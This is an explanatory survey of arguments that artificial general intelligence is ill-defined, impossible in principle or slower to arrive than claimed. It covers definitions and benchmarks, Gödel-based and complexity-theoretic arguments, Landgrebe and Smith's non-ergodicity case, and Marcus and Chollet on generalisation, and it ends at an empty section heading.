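# Arguments that AI may never reach general intelligence, or will arrive more slowly and manageably than expected

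## What artificial general intelligence means, and the separate ways to doubt it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. AI developers have pursued AGI for a long time, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it, whether today's methods lead to it, and how much it would change.

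They also disagree about what "AGI" means. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had just released. Hours later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester recounts the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* and takes a position closer to Huang's.

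### How developers make a current model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. To predict the last line of a proof well, a network needs some internal machinery that tracks the proof. Scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters, improved the predictions and produced abilities that nobody had directly trained for. By 2020, a model with 175 billion parameters could pick up a new task from a few examples (Bakshi, 2026, *What General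 Intelligence Requires*).

A second stage turns the predictor into something that follows instructions. Developers train the network on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a person or program scores them. Training then makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works best for tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests, because scoring them takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.

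Ordinary software called a harness then turns the model into an agent. The harness gives the model a goal, then repeatedly carries out the command the model writes (a click, a search, a line of code) and feeds back the result until the job ends. The model's parameters normally stay fixed, so the agent retains only what the harness stores, which can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, the same model scored 99.9%.

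As of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. The September version of Astra already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, after helping to solve long-standing open problems in the field. It can fill in forms, analyse scientific data, build a website and check that it works. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

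### Four definitions and one system

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." GPT-6 Astra does not meet that definition. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with an average of 65% of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later round with six models, none of which met the standard for an employee.

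AI does worse on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index collects real commissions, from architecture to animation, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's product is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, though the center did not test Astra. Even a high score would fall short of the charter's wording. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are self-contained, unlike whole jobs.

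Another common measure of AI's ability to do work is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators time people on many tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find where it crosses 50%. This relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds in coding, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, yet they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore describes a model's ability at a particular kind of work.

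*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, rather than by economic criteria. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test data, weights them equally, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them.

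As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had posted no score for Astra or any other 2026 model, but their rules limit what it could score. Proving new theorems would earn it no more points for mathematics than GPT-5 already received, because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. A system with no lasting memory also cannot score above 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalizes such gaps more heavily by replacing the plain average with a geometric mean, which a single near-zero score pulls down. Under this method, GPT-4's general knowledge score falls from 80 to 6.3 because it is perfect in four areas but zero in culture.

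François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, objected in 2019 that test scores measure skill, which a system can gain with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." Astra does best on this measure. On 96% of the game levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.

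The most general definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 proposed to score an agent $\pi$ by its performance in every computable environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute Astra's score, because the sum runs over infinitely many environments and no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The formula also doesn't specify a score above which an agent counts as an AGI.

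So Huang and Marcus could each have cited a respectable definition. Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, which Todd summarises in *Do we already have AGI?*: competent AGI beats the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, expert AGI beats 90% of them, and superintelligent AI beats everyone. Their 2025 update rated the systems of the day as "emerging", one level below competent. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts only intellectual work at a computer, requires parity with most experts, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

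### Five doubts

People who doubt AGI disagree widely about what stands in its way. Some think no machine could achieve it, because of either a limit on computation or some feature of living minds. Others think it is possible, but not with current methods. Bakshi, for instance, lists twenty-three properties that general intelligence would need and argues that continued scaling alone cannot supply them all. Someone could also think current methods would work but expect chips, electricity, data or money to run short first.

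The remaining two doubts concern what happens afterwards. The first is whether AGI would set off an explosion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods used to build its successors and each advance speeds up the next. A person can expect AGI and still deny that this would follow. The second is whether AI will affect work and society quickly, since firms and professions change slowly whatever the machines can do.

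These positions are partly linked. If AGI is impossible, present methods will not reach it, so building it with present methods would refute both doubts. But the doubts about an intelligence explosion and about how quickly AI will have large effects apply even without AGI. A system that could do AI research and little else might start an explosion, and a collection of narrow systems might upend the labour market.

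Astra's game scores gave anyone who held all five doubts in August reason to weaken one of them, the doubt about methods. Before launching its third test, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines: an AI might solve a new game, but only after far more trial and error than a person needs. Astra refuted this specific version of the doubt. Its scores have no bearing on whether the electricity supply can keep up, and they are no evidence that offices will change quickly. The month after ARC Prize's finding, Hong and colleagues observed that the economic impact of AI seemed to be growing more slowly than the number of tests on which it beats people.

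### Whether "general" intelligence is a coherent target

Another line of criticism denies that "general" refers to anything. It starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, whose version for optimisation David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a learner looks into the first two and must guess the third. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whatever the first two hold, one filling puts a 0 in the third and one puts a 1, so every guessing rule is right half the time when averaged over all eight. The theorem extends this to learning in general, so that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Learning works in practice because the world is not random in this way, and a learner succeeds when its built-in assumptions happen to suit the problems it meets.

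In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, used this to argue against AGI as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They start by arguing that humans seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen is the greatest chess player in history, but he plays poorly compared with a program that is not hard to write. Bats echolocate, which people cannot do well.

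From there the argument is a dilemma. If "general" means able to do anything computable, the goal is infeasible, both because of the no-free-lunch theorem and because finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves none for each. If it means covering the range of human abilities, the definition contradicts itself, since that range is narrow. The paper adds that a definition must be assessable, and its table of failures lists OpenAI's wording as both inconsistent and impossible to assess.

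Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. That is true, but almost all of those functions are patternless tables of values that nobody would want computed. Their own proposal also excludes such functions. It replaces AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is the capacity to adapt so as to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn tasks outside the human range that have utility. They measure SAI by speed of learning and do not define "utility".

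The energy argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Its proponents concede that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and they count a single model that routes queries to specialised parts of itself as a specialist. A model that does both mathematics and bookkeeping is therefore no counterexample, and the thesis rules out very little that companies are building. SAI is also a more demanding goal than the one it is meant to replace. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at every human task would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and come close to most definitions of superintelligence.

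A month earlier, Majumdar (2026) had put the criticism in mathematical form in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar argues that the statement "agent $A$ is an AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, a distribution $\mu$ of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ of computing power, time and data. The proof that the distribution matters uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The agent passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does.

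A further theorem concerns fragility. If a small share $\eta$ of a task the agent fails is mixed into the original distribution, the agent will fail the breadth requirement once $\eta$ exceeds the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Majumdar describes this as a collapse under "arbitrarily small" changes, which overstates the result, because only an agent already at the edge of failing is that fragile. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, more than four percentage points of the weight must shift onto tasks it cannot do before it fails the requirement.

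Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks and the evaluation. That is a fair criticism of Huang's three words, but forecasters can meet it. The Remote Labor Index supplies all four items: a family of freelance projects, a fixed sample of them, human judges who compare each product with a professional's, and a budget of up to 24 hours and, for Fable 5, $150 a project. The forecast "An AI will pass on 90% of these by 2030" therefore has a definite meaning, whether or not it is right.

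Majumdar objects that people differ in schooling, culture and tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point. In practice, evaluators choose one. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, DeepMind's ladder uses percentiles of skilled people, and the freelance index uses the person who did each job. Another objection is that a human range of abilities cannot count as "general", but psychologists have long used the word in a limited sense, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. They use "general intelligence" to mean a factor that explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, without implying that people have every ability, such as echolocation.

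Choosing a definition of AGI is partly a value judgment. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and interpret the dispute over AGI as a conflict of values. Someone who defines AGI by paid work, for example, has decided that paid work is what matters.

The incoherence argument has a limited use in predicting capability. It rules out a machine that excels at every conceivable task, and it gives a reason not to take success on one set of tasks as success on another. AI systems have earned near-perfect scores on puzzle games, for example, but failed at ordinary office work. The argument does not limit how well a system can do on any list of tasks that people care about, or how many such lists a single system can master. Majumdar accepts this, writing that the framework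 "does not argue against progress in artificial intelligence."

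## Arguments that general machine intelligence is impossible in principle

Three arguments go further than the charge of incoherence and are meant to show that no machine could ever have general intelligence. They come from mathematical logic, the theory of computation and the study of complex systems. If any of them is sound, no amount of money or computing power would let developers build a generally intelligent machine.

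### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved.

Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, G, that means "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can express. But "G has a proof" is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves G, which is what G states, so G is true. Gödel's second theorem, which follows from the first, is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove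 its own consistency.

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine follows a finite set of definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true and the machine cannot produce it.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
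4. So no machine can do everything a human mind can do.

An obvious response is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and that the same happens if engineers give the machine a rule for adding Gödel sentences forever. Alan Turing had already objected that a person can score such a "petty triumph" over only one machine at a time. Lucas thinks one at a time is enough, because anyone who holds that the mind is a machine must say which machine, and his argument can then be applied to that one.

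The argument breaks down at premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports wide consensus that the argument fails, and the standard objection goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel proved that if the system is consistent, then G is true. A machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and people have no general way to find that out. In Lucas's argument, the system supposedly matches the mathematician's own reasoning, so mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

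Lucas anticipated the objection that people may be inconsistent. He grants that they contradict themselves, but says these are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw one of the two statements when they notice. An inconsistent system would prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction, and sane people won't assert just anything. But a contradiction that nobody has noticed need not lead people to assert just anything. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. He also argues that we must assume our own consistency if we are to think at all, but an assumption can be necessary for thinking and still be false.

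Mathematicians can sometimes prove a system consistent by reasoning from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic in 1936. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that the outside assumptions must also be consistent, and that it is unclear how people could reason from outside themselves. Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly in 1967 that perhaps each of us is a machine but cannot find out which one. C. H. Whiteley showed that people face a similar limit, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

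The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument and, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), gave it a form in which nobody has to inspect the machine:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can know by reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it yields only truths. So she knows that F is sound, and that F′ is sound too, where F′ is F plus the assumption that she is F.
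3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But if she is F, she reasons just as F′ does, so F′ both can and cannot establish it.
5. The supposition was false, and no formal system captures her reasoning.

The weak point here is step 2. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to how mathematicians actually work. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Penrose answers that such mistakes can be corrected, and that only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true has to be sound. McDermott finds this too vague, and it is hard to see how this standard would have excluded Kempe's proof in 1885.

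Penrose also infers that consciousness depends on unknown physics operating in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Critics reply that the brain is too warm for such quantum effects to matter. Even if Penrose were right, the obstacle would apply only to ordinary computers, and engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics.

Gödel was more careful than those who later used his theorem. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, on the philosophical ground that reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer. As the logician Koellner stresses, Gödel did not argue that the theorems themselves rule out mechanising the mind.

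Even if premise 3 were true, the conclusion would matter little for AGI. Lucas accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and calls the question it could not answer "rather niggling, even trivial". GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics without having to certify its own consistency. Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complex artefact might "have a mind of its own" and answer its Gödel question correctly. He would no longer call it a machine, but it would still be an AGI.

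### Learning human behaviour as an intractable problem

Lucas denies that thinking is computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that it is, and therefore that some program behaves like a person. But they argue that nobody could find that program by learning from data, because the search would take too long.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. If the time grows like $2^n$, each extra bit of input doubles the work, and an input of 100 bits takes about $10^{30}$ steps.

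The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with advantages that no real engineer has. She can draw as many error-free samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the ways people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm $A$, within a given size limit, such that

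$$p_A\;\ge\;p_{\text{guess}}+\epsilon(n)$$

In this condition, $p_A$ is the probability that $A$ does something a person might do when it meets a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and described in up to $n$ bits. A random pick from all possible behaviours would be human-like with probability $p_{\text{guess}}$. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, provided that it shrinks no faster than one over some power of $n$. So Dr. Ingenia only has to beat random guessing slightly, and she only has to manage it with a small but non-negligible probability. The argument then runs:

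1. To build human-like AI by machine learning, one must solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Any fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. So nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in a feasible time.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver can sample pairs of an $n$-bit string $x$ and a single bit $y$. The solver knows that either some efficient program below a given size predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no program below that size does appreciably better than a coin toss, and must determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Premise 3 rests on the standard assumption that no such methods exist.

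Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems by supposing that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. They give the method the strings as "situations" and the bits as "behaviours", let it produce an algorithm, and test that algorithm on fresh samples. They repeat this many times and keep the best result. If that result clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, none exists. Every step is quick, so a fast learner would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, contradicting premise 3.

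The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning between premises 1 and 2. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets it be any distribution that a fast program can generate. Under the first meaning, premise 2 is unproved, because a method might learn well from human data and fail on the strange data of Perfect-vs-Chance. Under the second, premise 1 is false, because building a human-like AI doesn't require a method that can learn every such distribution.

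The difference matters because some distributions are unlearnable. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no feasible amount of data would reveal the pattern. Human behaviour has far more structure than a hash function's output. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. The mistake is to infer that one case is hard because the general problem is. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be satisfied at once is hard in general, but easy when each condition involves only two true-or-false variables.

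Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, since they hold that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include what people write on the paper, the learner sees the intermediate steps and the problem may become easy. If the data leave those steps out, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. People also mostly carry out known algorithms, many of which already exist as computer code that a learner could find in its training data. A repaired proof would also have to rule out learners whose built-in assumptions suit human behaviour, which the no-free-lunch theorem does not do.

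Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. His reply leaves that possibility open, but van Rooij and colleagues needed to rule it out. They present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem because they gave Dr. Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, such favourable conditions. But while they made her task easier in some ways, such as by giving her clean data, they also made it much harder by letting the data follow any distribution.

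Ordinary text offers a rough check if we treat a passage as the situation and the next word its author wrote as the behaviour. Language models predict that word far better than a random guess from their vocabulary, even after passages thousands of words long. No finite test can refute a theorem about what happens as $n$ grows without limit, but van Rooij and colleagues apply theirs to actual systems, which they say fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately". When a system seems human-like, they conclude that its testers were not critical enough. That inference would be reasonable if the theorem were sound and about human behaviour, but it is about arbitrary distributions.

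Premise 1 also equates behaving like a person with being as capable as one. An algorithm succeeds at AI-by-Learning only by choosing what people would choose, so finding a proof no human would have thought of would count against it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers, whether or not they are human-like. In 2026 Radboud University publicised a paper in which van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human thinking in research, but someone could accept that warning and still expect AGI.

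### Minds as complex, non-ergodic systems

Another line of argument starts from the openness of everyday life. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people cope with new situations through skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as explicit rules. The programs he had in mind consisted of such rules. In a book of 2022 that Philosophy News describes as a sort of spiritual descendant of Dreyfus's, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the claim to machines that learn. They restated it in October 2026. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

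1. Human intelligence is a product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past do not adequately represent their future.
3. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, either by writing equations or by training a network.
4. A machine with general intelligence would need such a model, because computers can only carry out mathematical models and intelligence depends on the working of the whole system.
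5. So there can be no AGI.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states. A jet engine is complicated but not complex, because engineers can write down equations for it.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity $X$ that takes the values $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$ at successive moments of one history,

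$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\dots+X_N}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{as } N \text{ grows}$$

The left side is the average along a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. In a bottle of still water, one molecule eventually travels everywhere, so its positions over a long enough period have the same spread as the positions of all the molecules at one moment.

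Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ times the original stake, so the typical factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$, a loss of about 5%. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,000 because a few are very lucky, while the median player has about 52 cents.

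The example counts against premise 3. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model the game exactly, as shown in the last paragraph. The odds stay the same in every round, so a learner that watched enough past rounds could work them out and give good advice. For instance, it could advise players to stake only a quarter of their wealth each time, which turns the typical 5% loss into a gain of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith concede that this game is easier to model than real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

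Landgrebe and Smith point to change in the process that produces the data. The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that a model will meet the same distribution of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith treat a failure of that assumption as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic even though the odds never change. They are right that people's circumstances keep changing and that good training results then don't guarantee later performance, but this doesn't show that the model will fail. When they ask whether learning systems could stay reliable under sustained change, they write that they "remain confident" the answer is no.

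### Universal approximation and computable physics

Defenders of AGI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. A neural network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network should closely approximate it.

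Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the argument from the universal approximation theorem. First, the theorem states that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. Second, it covers a bounded range of inputs, whereas the world keeps producing new kinds. Third, it assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, which they doubt. The first answer is enough to show that the theorem does not prove AGI is achievable. The third is weaker, because a response that depends on history is still a function of that history. People respond differently to the same remark on different days, but a network can take the preceding conversation, or a record of the whole week, as part of its input.

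A more ambitious defence appeals to physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The universal computer in his version was a quantum one. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it, and a simulated brain would presumably be as intelligent as the original.

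Landgrebe and Smith first object, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. They also object that a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them, and nobody could measure all that. This is a good reason not to expect AGI from such a simulation. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and they claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state, not that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone did. Rapaport (2024) objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and have not ruled out other kinds of theory.

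Their last objection is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, and so could not forecast an open environment. But a living person is also only one course of events and cannot make such forecasts either. If a simulated accountant did the accounts as well as the real one, it would not matter that neither could predict the next recession.

### Modelling a person and matching one

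Premise 4, that AGI would need a model of the whole human system, is the most doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith support it by observing that psychiatric illness and intoxication impair thinking even when most of the brain still works. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that a machine of another design needs the same ones. A program can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess without a model of Carlsen. Simon (2023), in a review of their book, says its linchpin is the claim that AI cannot "adequately or synoptically" model complex dynamical systems. But a synoptic model covers the whole system, while an adequate one covers whatever its purpose requires. Rapaport adds that perfection may be unnecessary and even unhelpful.

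People also have only the past to learn from, including their own experience, what others have told them, and whatever evolution built into their brains. Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless hold that the brain can respond suitably to unpredictable events "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. But if materialism is true, the brain is a physical object shaped entirely by its past, and it can still cope with a changing future. Evolution produced it without a mathematical model of the brain. To rule out AGI, one would have to show that training cannot produce anything with the same ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model that developers fitted to a sample, and that much practical skill operates below consciousness, where no one could collect training data. The first point is a difference between networks and brains, but they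 don't show that it prevents machines from handling novelty. The second, if true, would limit one way of learning skills, but a machine could generate its own data by practising a task.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material held out of training. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar puzzle games counts against the prediction in that form, although those games were closed and deterministic, unlike the settings Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. Much of their essay argues that training data have contaminated popular benchmarks, but they acknowledge that a flawed test cannot prove a capability impossible.

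The argument also risks proving too much. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and "all of inanimate nature" as complex systems, so if non-ergodicity ruled out useful models, it would rule out most of applied science. They avoid this by allowing partial models. *Why machines do not understand*, their 2023 reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. This comparison helps their opponents, because forecasting models leave out most of what happens in the atmosphere yet predict next week's weather better than anyone can by looking at the sky. To exclude AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to specify how complete a model must be to support a given ability, which they do not do.

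In an earlier, more specific version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) claimed that AGI must be able to emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do so because no mathematical model of dialogue is possible. Programs now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith respond in *Intelligence. And what computers still can’t do* that such programs know nothing and "merely compute the most likely symbol output sequence". That is a claim about understanding, and one could accept it and still ask what work the programs can do. If a program can converse well and still not count as emulating dialogue, it is unclear why an AGI would need to emulate dialogue.

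Not everyone who doubts that AGI is possible shares the reassurance in the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Ragnar Fjelland's contribution to a 2024 issue of the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* (12:5+6), which included a symposium on the book, is titled "Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world".

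## Whether language models can reason beyond their training data

Gary Marcus and François Chollet accept that machines could have general intelligence, but they doubt that a neural network can reach it just by learning from examples. They think such a network handles new cases only when those cases resemble the examples it learned from.

Marcus illustrated the problem in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) with a small network that learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, a person who had seen the same examples would answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. Training only adjusted the parameters for the last digit to produce a 0, so nothing in the network represents the rule "repeat whatever you are given". Marcus concluded that intelligence needs explicit symbols and variables, which let a rule apply to any input.

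Chollet regards large language models as vast stores of patterns and small procedures absorbed from text. A prompt retrieves the ones that fit, and the model blends them, which works if the store contains something close enough. This is interpolation, or filling in between known points. For new problems, Chollet proposes program search, in which a computer tries many short programs until one reproduces every example it has been given, while a neural network suggests which to try first.

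In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the region that the training examples enclose. Networks often handle such examples well, so the argument that models can only interpolate fails if "interpolate" means staying inside that region. The argument has to be that a model can apply and combine the methods in its training data but cannot find others.

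### Neurosymbolic systems

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with software that follows explicit rules exactly. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in January 2024. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, its rule-following software first derives everything it can from the givens, but this isn't enough to complete the proof. A language model then suggests adding the midpoint of the base. With that point, the software can show that the two halves of the triangle are congruent, so the angles are equal. The language model's suggestion is a guess, but the proof is logically valid because the software derives each step by rule.

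By this definition, a language model that writes a program and runs it is also part of a neurosymbolic system. Most current agents do this, so the companies that build them could make rapid progress even if neural networks need symbolic help.

### Apple's puzzles

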